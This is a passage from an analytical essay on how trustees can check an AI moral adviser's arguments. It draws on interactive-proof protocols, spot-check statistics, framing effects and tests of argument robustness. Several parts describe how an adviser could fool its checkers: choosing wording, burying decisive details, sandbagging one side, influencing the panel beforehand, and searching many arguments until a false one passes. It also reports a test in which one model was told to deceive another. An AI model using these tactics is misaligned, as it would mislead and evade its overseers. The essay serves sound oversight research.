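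The verifier saves a copy of the model's state just after the model has settled on its list. It asks for one entry, restores the saved copy, and asks for the next. The restored model has no record of earlier requests, so it can't tailor its answers to them. A dishonest prover in sum-check would benefit from restarting the exchange, but here only the verifier can do so. The protocol works even against provers with unlimited computing power. It fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset, and it requires the verifier to control the computer the model runs on, which a charity using a company's model over the internet doesn't.

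Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on between 256 and 67 million (2<sup>26</sup>) six-pixel samples of one image, and output whether a majority of the answers supported a given digit. Because overturning the majority typically required changing about 30% of the answers, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries at every size to make the chance of accepting a false result less than one in a trillion. For the largest computation, this was about 840,000 times fewer queries than evaluating it directly.

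The prover took about 60 times as long as simply running the large computations. The verifier saved time only when there were more than about seven million glimpses, because looking up the classifier's answers took almost no time. Human judgements are expensive, so the number of queries matters much more for a panel.

The experiment had favourable conditions, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They used 50 images for which the majority was already robust with 256 glimpses. A verifier could also have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many glimpses itself. The trustees could likewise sample cases themselves. If the panel favours the future people in 38% of all cases, a random sample of 90 would show a majority for them less than 1% of the time.

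An adviser becomes useful when the procedure processes the answers further, or uses earlier answers to choose later questions. Serious moral deliberation does both. But such procedures are harder to make robust, since one early answer can determine everything that follows.

### How many judgements does a false conclusion need?

The table shows how well random checks work when a false conclusion requires different shares of the judgements to be wrong.

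| Share of judgements that must be wrong | Chance that 90 checks miss them all | Checks that reduce this chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Below one in a trillion | 13 |
| 5% | 1% | 90 |
| 1% | 40% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 4,603 |

If a false conclusion needs 5% of the judgements to be wrong, 90 checks are almost as good as checking everything. If one wrong judgement in 1,000 is enough, 90 checks would catch that error only about 9% of the time. Suppose an adviser's claims about such procedures are right one time in ten, and its true claims always pass. Its claim alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. Passing 90 checks raises the ratio to about 11 in the first case, but only to 0.12 in the second.

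Many moral arguments are fragile. The charity's case for future generations might draw on hundreds of judgements about which disasters are likely and how badly they would hurt people. Even if all of those judgements are right, the conclusion could still fail if suffering matters more at some times than at others. Arguments about abortion often depend on when a developing human acquires moral standing. The argument for the repugnant conclusion needs only a few moral premises, and rejecting any one of them blocks the conclusion.

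If the trustees know which judgement is decisive, they can put that question to the panel first, rather than hope a random check finds it, and use random checks for the rest. This saves them from checking hundreds of less important answers. But they still have to judge the premise they found hard in the first place, and the proof system doesn't help them do that.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. A procedure could ask the same question in several ways, or ask several people and take the majority answer. The charity could ask about 1,000 particular cases of suffering at different times, instead of asking once whether suffering matters equally whenever it occurs. A false report about the general pattern would then have to contain many false answers. Chen and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and list turning it into a theory as an open problem.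 They also say researchers still need to find out which realistic tasks are robust.

### What the theorems assume about people

In both papers, an answer on the prover's list is wrong if it differs from the oracle's answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that these papers treat the human judgements as defining what is correct, so the oracle can't be wrong. If the panel cares too little about future people, an adviser who accurately predicts the panel's answers will still pass every check.

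Robustness does offer some protection against the panel's mistakes. If a procedure can tolerate 5% of answers changing and the panel misjudges fewer than 5% of the cases, the procedure gives the same recommendation as it would with a flawless panel. The trustees would need some reason to think the panel's mistakes are that rare.

Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function, whose answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. But people may judge the same case differently after a moving story, at the end of a long session, or when the facts are described differently. A fixed list of questions removes part of the problem, because the adviser can't choose the wording. But if the adviser writes the cases, it can pick whichever accurate description will get the answer it wants. It can then report that answer truthfully, and the spot check will confirm it. An adviser that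 talks to the panel beforehand can also change the judgements that serve as the oracle.

People also disagree with one another, so the trustees have to decide whose answer counts. Suppose they define the correct answer to each question as the one most people would give, and 80% of people give it. If the trustees check each entry by asking one randomly chosen person, even an honest adviser will almost certainly fail at least one of 90 checks. Asking 31 people about each entry and taking the majority gives an honest adviser a better than 99% chance of passing them all, but requires 2,790 answers. For the same reliability on questions that split people 55 to 45, the trustees would need roughly 1,400 people per entry. Controversial moral questions, for which people most want advice, therefore need the most answers to check.

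Taking a majority vote helps only with mistakes that people make independently. If each person independently has a 60% chance of judging a premise correctly, the majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. But if everyone misjudges the same 40% of premises, the majority will be right 60% of the time, however many people vote. Asking about the premise in several ways doesn't help either when people hold a mistaken belief rather than misread the question.

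Shared mistakes are a realistic worry. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human biases can lead to systematic errors when people check the work of more capable AI systems. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. An adviser who helps to design a moral procedure might similarly make it depend on questions that people judge poorly. Choosing the checks at random would not help, because the panel would repeat its mistake each time the trustees asked.

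Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, try to reduce this weakness in debate by relying on arguments that would still hold if a fraction *ε* of human judgements were wrong, whichever ones they were. They want assumptions about people that experiments can verify. A commenter on their post asked how anyone could verify *ε* when many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers. In ethics, researchers could measure how often an adviser mispredicts a panel's judgements, but not how often the panel is morally mistaken.

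### When the person checking makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the trustees never make a mistake when they compare an answer with the adviser's list. In 2025 Zhang and Sedoc stated this kind of assumption as the "effective verifier" condition. Sedoc and colleagues say the verifier must be able to confirm valid responses and identify errors before reaching a fatigue limit. They attribute Haiku's poor results on Humanity's Last Exam to a failure of this condition.

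The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues allows for human error. Let *f* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *h* be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim gets through whenever the person makes a mistake. It then passes each check with probability at most

1 − *h*(1 − *f*).

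If a false conclusion needs 5% of the judgements to be wrong, *f* is 0.95. Suppose the trustees carry out nine checks in ten correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 0.955, and survives 90 checks with probability at most 1.6%, compared with 1% if every check were carried out correctly. About ten more checks would bring the limit back down to 1%.

Mistakes affect true claims much more. A single mistake can make the trustees reject an honest adviser, so the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all 90 checks is 0.9<sup>90</sup>, or less than one in 10,000. To guarantee a true claim a 90% chance of passing, the trustees could make no more than about one mistake in 850 checks. They could repeat any failed check, but this would also give a false claim another chance to pass, so they would have to include repeats in the calculation.

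Dividing the work into small pieces can help if each piece is easy enough. In one example, a person who can spend only limited effort checks a matrix product either by multiplying the matrices in full or by running Freivalds's test five times. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a false product passes the full multiplication at most 6.2% of the time and the five tests at most 3.3% of the time. A true product passes the full multiplication at least 94% of the time and the five tests at least 91% of the time. These rates are based on assumed figures for how demanding each task is, and nobody has measured them in people.

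The conference schedule example has the same difficulty as an argument with one decisive premise. The schedule must satisfy 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and a faulty schedule may break only one of them. An organiser who picks requirements at random and checks nine in ten correctly needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss a fault at most 1% of the time, so random checking is a poor method when the list is short and one item can decide the matter.

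The trustees don't have to choose every question at random. Zhang and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if each question has a fixed chance of being a random one, so the trustees can use the other questions to pursue anything an adviser's answer makes them doubt. If that chance is one half and there are no slips, 182 questions give the same guarantee as 90 random checks.

The adviser may also affect how well the trustees check. The value of *h* has to hold for every possible adviser, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that makes the trustees likely to make mistakes. For example, an adviser could hide the detail that matters in a long, technically correct description of a moral case. An average success rate measured with ordinary advisers would not establish *h* for an adviser that was trying to confuse people.

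Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with AI models in both roles. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the GPQA Diamond questions and told it to argue for wrong ones. Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet without a prescribed set of checks, and accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time. When they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer 9.1% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. Haiku did well, but the test covered only two ways of cheating, and a proof system needs a bound on the error rate that holds for all of them.

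### Who chooses the procedure?

Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees, because their theorems apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. The charity avoids this problem by asking what its procedure would recommend. This has a definite answer once the trustees have settled the panel, the questions and the rule for combining the answers, provided the panel behaves like a fixed oracle.

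However, the procedure contains moral premises of its own. The trustees decided to compare one living person with ten future people, to count every case equally, and to let a bare majority decide. If they had offered five future people instead of ten, or required a two-thirds majority, the same panel might have produced the opposite recommendation. Someone who dislikes the result can reject one of these choices, just as they could reject a premise in an ordinary argument. An adviser that suggests the procedure can also try many versions and propose one that gives the result it wants.

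Human judgements about cases can therefore replace some of the axioms, but the rule that turns those judgements into a recommendation is still an axiom. The trustees could ask the panel to choose the rule too, but the recommendation might then depend on that single answer, which random checks would probably miss.

Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody can describe. In their protocols, the verifier has an exact specification of the computation the prover should have carried out, but is too weak to do it alone. Trustees who want to know what they would conclude after ideal reflection have no such specification, because nobody has written down the steps of ideal reflection.

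## What can be tested about a moral argument when nobody knows the right answer?

The trustees can test moral judgements without knowing the right answer. They can check whether a verdict changes when only the wording does, or whether the adviser could have talked them into the opposite view just as easily. This is similar to weighing a suitcase twice. Two different results show that at least one is wrong. Two matching results show less, because a scale that always reads two kilos too high would also give the same result twice.

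### Changing the order and the wording

Early experiments on how people judge philosophical puzzles mostly used participants without philosophical training. Some philosophers replied that the results might not apply to experts, an argument Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this defence by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders.

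One pair of cases came from the trolley problem. In "Switch", you can divert a runaway boxcar away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In "Push", you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch almost as harshly. People who saw Switch first tended to accept it, but still condemned Push afterwards. The order affected philosophers about as much as non-philosophers.

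The order in which philosophers saw the cases also seemed to affect which principles they accepted. The doctrine of double effect says that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, also varied, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a PhD who worked on ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. If this effect is real, an adviser could influence which moral premises a listener accepts just by choosing the order of its examples.

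*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, in which the effect on principles did not appear. 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. But the effect on judgements about cases was as clear as before. The experiment also added a case called "Drop", in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the man so that nobody has to push him. The table shows how many participants gave both cases in a pair the same moral rating.

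| Participants and cases | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists shifted more than the other philosophers, but this difference could be due to chance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and asked them to think about other versions of each case and other ways of describing it. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order in which they saw the cases affected their answers no less. The order also had no less effect on philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem, or on those who said they already had a stable opinion about it.

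Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The first programme's outcome can be described as 200 people who "will be saved" or 600 who "will die". Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when told how many people would be saved, and 79% when told how many would die. For other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

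Experts who know the puzzle did not show a smaller effect. This counts against one possible defence, that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and so take the two descriptions to differ in meaning, because experts should then have been less affected. Participants who had just seen a similar case in the opposite wording split more evenly between the two programmes, so seeing both descriptions seems to weaken the influence of each.

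The trustees could run this test on themselves. Half of them could read the adviser's examples in one order and half in reverse, or one half could read about lives saved and the other about deaths. If the two halves reach different conclusions, the adviser's presentation affected the result. The test doesn't show which half is right, or that the argument is bad. If both halves agree, they may share an opinion that no argument would have changed.

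### Do AI advisers give steady verdicts?

The trustees can test the adviser the same way. This is easier than testing people, because in a new session the model has no record of its earlier answer.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had four models judge who was at fault, then changed how each story was told while keeping the conflict the same. Changing a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than the models' ordinary inconsistency, since they disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time on identical text. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

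Changing the instructions affected the verdicts most. The researchers asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or gave no instructions at all. A model gave the same verdict all three ways only 35.7% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but having newer kinds of model reason at length before answering made the verdicts only slightly more stable.

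Irrelevant emotional material can also shift models' moral judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that putting it before a moral question can shift them by more than 30%, even when the right answer seems obvious.

Another test is whether a model's choices fit any ranking at all. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models repeatedly choose the worse of two wrongs, such as physically hurting someone or being disloyal. The choices can form a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C. In 36 of 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, though often only weakly. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set,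 Grok moved physical harm from the worst of seven kinds of wrong to sixth. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so these results may not describe how they behave when they can reason.

An adviser that fails such a test isn't choosing by weighing the wrongs on a fixed scale, whatever reasons it gives for its verdicts. Passing is weaker evidence, as Wasson and colleagues point out, because a process with no moral content could also produce a consistent ranking. For example, a model that always chose the option with the longer description would pass.

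The tester also has to decide which changes are irrelevant, so even a test without an answer key relies on some judgement about what ought to matter. For example, a first-person account may reveal something about the narrator's attitude that a neutral summary leaves out, and a different verdict might then be reasonable.

### Having the adviser argue both sides

In the opposite-side test, an adviser makes its best case for a claim to one group of people and its best case against it to another. Suppose 80% of the first group accept the claim and 78% of the second group reject it. Even if that small difference arose because the claim is true, being persuaded of the claim would have a likelihood ratio of only 80/78, or about 1.03, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 50.6%. Scott Alexander had roughly this experience by accident when he found Velikovsky's books and the rebuttals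 equally convincing.

Despite this result, one of the two arguments may be sound, but these listeners can't tell it from the other.

Suppose the adviser persuades 80% of people when it argues for the claim, but only 20% when it argues for the claim's denial. The gap shows which side people's judgement favours when a skilled arguer argues both as well as it can. If their judgement tends to favour the truth on such questions, people could be up to four times as likely to be persuaded of the claim if it is true as if it is false. But if they share a prejudice, the same gap could count against the claim. Audiences in 1800, for example, would probably have been much easier to persuade that women should not vote than that they should.

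The test depends on trusting the audience rather than the adviser. The adviser argues both sides, so it doesn't matter how often it would have chosen the true one, but it has to try equally hard on each. An adviser that wants the claim to win can deliberately argue weakly against it, and the trustees would see a large gap between the two cases. They could guard against this by having a rival adviser also argue both sides, and using the most persuasive case made for each.

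They also need a third group that hears no argument. If 80% of people believed the claim from the start and neither case changed anyone's mind, the result would also be 80% and 20%.

Measuring a small difference takes many people. With 100 listeners on each side, the margin of error for the difference between 80% and 78% is about 11 points. Reducing it to two points would take about 3,200 listeners on each side. A single trustee can still ask for both cases in separate sessions, but the order may influence the result.

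AI models often fail a version of this test when they are the judges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, who gave models opposing accounts of conflicts from the same Reddit forum. In nearly half of the cases, the models sided with whichever party's account they read.

### Can contradictory arguments both score well?

Barstad, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, has proposed a more systematic version. It tests rules for judging arguments instead of testing one argument at a time. An early draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, develops the idea from mathematical proofs:

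1. An AI system breaks its argument into a network of small steps, each of which a person could judge in perhaps 3 to 30 minutes.
2. Other systems predict how human reviewers would judge each step, including how confident they would be and whether they would find the wording clear.
3. A scoring rule combines these predictions into a score for the whole network.
4. The AI system tries to build a high-scoring network for a claim and another for its denial.

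If both networks score well, the rule has what Barstad calls wiggle room, since an AI could lead reviewers to either conclusion through steps they accept. The designers can then make the rule stricter and try again. They might admit only steps that reviewers would be very confident about, or give more weight to reviewers who are hard to talk into contradictions. Predicting the reviewers' answers spares people from reading thousands of arguments from a system that may be trying to manipulate them, and allows networks far longer than any person could check.

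In population ethics, we can tell in advance that some rules would fail. Arrhenius's theorem shows that four plausible conditions can't all be true. If reviewers would accept each condition, an AI can build one network that asserts one of them and another that uses the other three to prove it false. Every step in both networks is acceptable. The designers can remove this contradiction only by making the rule reject at least one condition or a step in the proof, and they would need a reason for their choice.

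A scoring rule that never gives high scores to two contradictory arguments can still be wrong. For example, a rule that gives zero to every argument for helping future generations would meet that standard on this question, but only because it rules out one answer in advance. Barstad recognises this problem and suggests limiting which rules an AI may propose, then checking whether different permitted rules support contradictory conclusions. If they don't, the result depends less on any one rule, though all the permitted rules might still share a bias.

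The proposal also needs a system that does its best on every request, including when asked to argue for something it would rather people didn't believe. An AI that secretly held back would make a bad rule look reliable. Barstad doesn't know how hard this requirement would be to meet. Barstad also notes that mathematics and software contain relatively little ambiguity, and that wiggle room may be difficult to remove in other fields.

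### Predicting whether you will still agree

The modest test of ideal reflection, in which an adviser predicts a trustee's views a month ahead, can also show how well a particular argument holds up. Before the trustees read the argument, the adviser records how likely each one is to accept its conclusion after studying the strongest objections other people can find. Someone else keeps the forecasts sealed until the month is over.

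An adviser's high success rate at predicting whether people will keep accepting an argument may not show skill. Suppose 85 out of 100 people who accept an argument still accept it a month later. An adviser that predicts continued agreement for all of them will be right 85% of the time without knowing anything about them individually. To show skill, it has to identify in advance many of the 15 who will change their minds. If it gives each person in a large group a 90% chance of still agreeing and only 60% do, it has overestimated how well its case survives objections.

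Asking people whether their opinions are stable is a poor substitute for this test, since philosophers who reported stable opinions on the trolley problem were no less affected by the order in which they read the cases. The timing of the test also matters, because much of the effect of a political conversation with an AI disappears within a month.

An adviser can make its own forecasts come true, for example by continuing to talk to the trustees throughout the month or by warning them in advance that only heartless people will object. The trustees should therefore decide beforehand who will choose the objections, stop talking to the adviser once it has made its argument, and check the argument for attempts to discredit critics.

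Even a fair and correct forecast shows only that the trustee's view lasted. People stick to views for many reasons, including pride and money already spent. A more demanding forecast would also predict what each trustee would have concluded after hearing the opposite case first. The charity could test this by randomly assigning which case each trustee hears first, then letting everyone study both. If trustees mostly keep whichever view they heard first, their continued agreement depends more on the order than on the argument.

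### Measuring coherence

Philosophers often test a moral view by how well its principles fit judgements about particular cases. When the two conflict, they revise one or the other until everything fits, a state known as reflective equilibrium. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned this informal method into one that a computer can follow.

Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and a theory is a consistent set of principles chosen from the same list. The computer gives each combination of commitments and theory a score based on three things:

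- Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences.
- Faithfulness is higher when the person has kept more of their original commitments.

In the main examples, account makes up 35% of the score, systematicity 55% and faithfulness 10%. The computer finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. The score never falls, and the process always stops.

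A small example, with simplified labels, has two principles, P and Q, and five judgements about cases. P implies judgements 1, 2 and 3 and rules out 4. Q implies judgements 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 2. Someone who starts by accepting Q and judgements 1, 2 and 3 contradicts themselves, because Q rules out 2. The process replaces Q with P, which explains all three judgements.

Someone who starts with all five judgements and neither principle has two equally good options. They can adopt P, reject judgement 4 and drop judgement 5, or adopt Q, reject judgement 2 and drop judgement 1. In the model, the choice between them is random. Two people could therefore start with identical moral views, reason perfectly by the model's standards, and end up contradicting each other.

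Later simulations with the same model used thousands of randomly generated sets of arguments to examine how common this is. When the process reached a fully coherent state with the best possible score, a single starting point led to only one such state about 77% of the time. When two different starting points each led to only one such state, it was the same one in about 27% of cases. The process brought people's views closer together but usually left some disagreement. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model and finds that whole communities rarely settle on a small number of equilibria, even when every member is guaranteed to reach one. A 2013 forum comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, suggests that real people might not settle at all, because their conclusions could keep changing as they go back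 over old arguments.

For the trustees, the most useful part of the model is its list of original commitments. Each trustee can write down their views on a range of cases before the adviser speaks, then count how many they would have to abandon to accept its conclusion. The count shows how much they would give up in total, which is easy to overlook when an adviser asks for one small concession at a time. A large count doesn't prove the adviser wrong, since the original views may have been bad.

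Coherence also depends on the weights. With little weight on faithfulness, a neat theory can override almost everything someone started with, while a high weight preserves their prejudices. Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set the weights. An adviser free to set them could choose weights that lead to its preferred conclusion.

### Asking several different advisers

If one adviser's view depends on where it started, the trustees could ask several that started in different places. Forethought's essay on AI and philosophy describes two ways of producing such advisers. In one, the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning instead of on whether they reach the right conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. Each improved generation then grades the next. Developers could build several ladders separately and trust the answers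 that the resulting systems agree on.

The other is the researcher Carl Shulman's plan to give philosophical questions to whichever system does best on verifiable ones. Developers would make the competing systems reason differently. For instance, one might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases and another on simple general theories. The essay suggests combining the views of several top performers, so that no single system's quirks decide the outcome.

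If a question has a single right answer and two advisers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between them doesn't show that they are right, because they may have made the same mistake.

Using advisers from rival companies can rule out some shared mistakes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and gets an answer that suits the company. If a competitor's model recommends the same rule, bias towards OpenAI is a less likely explanation, although both models might still share a bias towards AI companies in general.

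Shared moral assumptions are harder to avoid, because developers train nearly all language models on human writing. Forethought's essay says AI systems will probably pick up many human intuitions this way, and it considers this an advantage because a system without feelings could still learn that pain is bad. But the systems would also pick up common human errors. Philosophers would do the first grading on the ladder, and the order and wording of questions influence them as easily as anyone else. Shulman's plan tests how the systems reason, but good results in physics don't show that a system started from the right moral intuitions.

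Suppose five advisers each have a 0.6 probability of being right about a moral question, and their mistakes are independent. If all five support a claim, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6. Now suppose that on half of such questions all five repeat the same human intuition, which is also right 60% of the time. The ratio for a unanimous verdict falls to about 1.7, little more than the 1.5 from a single adviser.

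Averaging can also make different models appear to share a stable set of values. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its tests, four of the five models had almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had also ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings the models had given in individual tests.

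The trustees can look for shared errors by asking the advisers questions whose answers are known, such as questions about history. If the advisers' wrong answers usually match, their agreement about ethics deserves less weight. Differing wrong answers are encouraging, but the advisers may still have learned their ethics from the same books.

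## How much evidential value does partial checking restore?

Trustees can check a moral argument's logic by machine, compare its factual claims with evidence, and test whether people still accept its other steps when they are reworded. How much these checks should change the trustees' confidence in the conclusion depends on what is left unchecked and on how many arguments the adviser could choose from.

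### One argument, step by step

Charities already have to take sides on population ethics. Dickens mentions in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* an earlier proof that the charity evaluator GiveWell can't make its recommendations without a controversial view on the subject. Suppose the adviser wants the charity to campaign for a grant to new parents, because society should create many more people. It gives this argument:

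1. The grant would lead to a million extra births.
2. Nearly all of the people born would have lives worth living.
3. Nobody else would be worse off.
4. If a policy adds people whose lives are worth living and leaves nobody else worse off, it makes things better.
5. Society ought to adopt any policy that makes things better.
6. So society ought to pay the grant.

A proof assistant would reject this version. Step 2 covers nearly all of the new people, but step 4 applies only if all of them have lives worth living. The adviser can repair the argument by adding "nearly all" to step 4. The argument is then valid, but step 4 now implies that many good lives can make up for a few miserable ones, which some people deny. The check has exposed a moral premise that a reader could easily have missed.

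| Step | Label | What the trustees can check | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkable against facts | Birth rates in places with similar grants | Whether those places are comparable |
| 2 | Partly factual, partly a moral premise | How satisfied people are with their lives | How good a life must be to be worth living |
| 3 | Partly factual, partly a moral premise | Effects on wages, housing and pollution | Whose losses count, and whether animals' do |
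| 4 | Moral premise, testable for stability | Whether wording or order changes people's answers | Whether it is true |
| 5 | Moral premise, testable for stability | The same | Whether it is true |
| 6 | Checked by machine | Whether it follows from steps 1 to 5 | Whether each term keeps its meaning throughout |

Suppose a trustee gives the logic and each of the first three steps an 80% chance of being right, and steps 4 and 5 a 60% chance each. If these chances are independent, the argument is sound with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.6<sup>2</sup>, or about 15%. Checking the logic and the first three steps can raise this to at most 36%, by removing all doubt about them. But if the adviser then persuades the trustee to be 80% confident in each of steps 4 and 5, the probability rises to 64%, and none of the checks shows whether that increase was justified.

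The adviser also chose the premises. It could have replaced step 4 with the principle that a policy makes things better only if it benefits people who will exist anyway. Many people find that principle plausible too, and with it the argument would no longer support the grant.

A term's meaning can also shift between steps. "Worth living" might mean that a person is glad to be alive, or only that their pleasures slightly outweigh their pains. Step 2 is easier to accept with the weaker meaning, and step 4 with the stronger one. The trustees can ask for a definition and use it in both steps, but the adviser may have several definitions to offer.

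The argument also omits other uses of the money. Under step 5, society should adopt any policy that makes things better, even if spending the same money elsewhere would do far more good. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal an omission like this. *Believe Me*, an essay about AI and news, gives the example of immigration, where a reporter could write one accurate, thorough story about overstretched city services and another about refugees escaping persecution.

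McKenna thinks people need a representative sample of the arguments on a question, with the central ones from every side and a proportionate number of weaker ones. But people will disagree about whether a sample is representative. A moral realist, for instance, will probably expect a fair sample to favour realism.

### Searching for an argument that passes

Dickens thinks AI might be good at finding premises for philosophical proofs, because it can go through ideas faster than people. An adviser can use the same speed to search for premises that support a conclusion it has already chosen, and a list of 20 plausible principles gives it 1,140 different sets of three to try.

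Suppose a panel's check wrongly passes 1% of bad arguments, and the adviser tries *n* independent bad arguments for a false conclusion. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is above 99.99% for 1,000 attempts. The table compares this check with a proof protocol whose soundness error is 2<sup>−40</sup>. The likelihood ratios assume that the adviser takes the true side one time in ten and can always find a passing argument for the true side.

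| Attempts | Chance that a false conclusion passes the 1% check | Likelihood ratio from passing it | Chance that a false conclusion passes the proof protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.2 | 1 in 110 billion |
| 100 | 63% | 0.18 | 1 in 11 billion |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.11 | 1 in 1.1 billion |

Once the adviser has made 1,000 attempts, passing the panel's check is no stronger evidence than the adviser's ordinary persuasion. A newspaper columnist who tries three bad arguments gets one past the panel only about 3% of the time. The panel could therefore have an excellent record with human arguers and still be useless against a much more capable one.

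A prover would need about 760 billion attempts to have an even chance of getting a false claim past the proof protocol. A verifier who chooses each challenge during the conversation would see the failures and stop long before that. Some systems replace the conversation with a fixed scrambling function that computes the challenges from the prover's message. A prover can then test its attempts in private, so these systems need a much smaller probability of error. If that probability is 2<sup>−128</sup> per attempt, the chance that any of a trillion trillion attempts succeeds is below one in 100 trillion. Nobody knows how to reduce a panel's error in this way, because the panel may make the same mistake each time.

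The economics paper *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models what a listener should believe when an arguer's search for arguments is hidden. The arguer wants the listener to accept a claim that is initially as likely to be true as false. The arguer can pay to look for arguments, can't invent them, and can hide unfavourable ones. In the paper's example, each argument points towards the truth with probability 7/8. If the arguer could look only once, a favourable argument would make the claim 87.5% likely.

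If winning is worth the effort of about 4.6 to 7.1 searches, an arguer who needs one favourable argument will try again after a first failure. The listener knows this, so should be only 81% confident in the arguer's conclusion after seeing one. If the listener demands two favourable arguments, that confidence should rise to 95%, because an arguer on the wrong side usually fails early and gives up.

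This remedy works only if searching is costly. Once winning is worth eight times the cost of a search, the arguer will keep searching until it finds a favourable argument, whichever side is true, so a single argument is no evidence. If winning is worth a million times the cost, a listener in this model would have to demand more than 125,000 arguments. If searching is free, no number is enough, and for an AI adviser another search may cost almost nothing. Felgenhauer and Schulte also show that when a listener can take in only a limited number of arguments, an arguer with enough at stake can't persuade a rational listener.

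Setting a stricter standard for each argument can backfire. Felgenhauer and Xu (2021), in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, consider a researcher who can either run honest experiments or fake a result. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true. An honest experiment that is right 70% of the time supports the claim 42% of the time, but one that is right 90% of the time supports it only 34% of the time. A journal that insists on the more accurate experiment makes honest work less likely to succeed, which may lead an ambitious researcher to cheat. Felgenhauer and Xu conclude that the required standard should be no higher for methods that people can manipulate than for methods they can't. If the trustees demand extremely convincing moral arguments, they may also encourage the adviser to tailor its arguments to them instead of looking for good ones.

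### What limits the effect of search

The 1,000 attempts may not be independent. If they are variations on 20 ideas, and all the versions of an idea pass or fail together, the chance that a false conclusion passes the 1% check is about 18%. If all 1,000 depend on a single premise that the panel will either accept or reject, the chance is 1%. But an adviser that learns from each failure can succeed more often than one that guesses independently, and an adviser that knows the panel well may not need many attempts.

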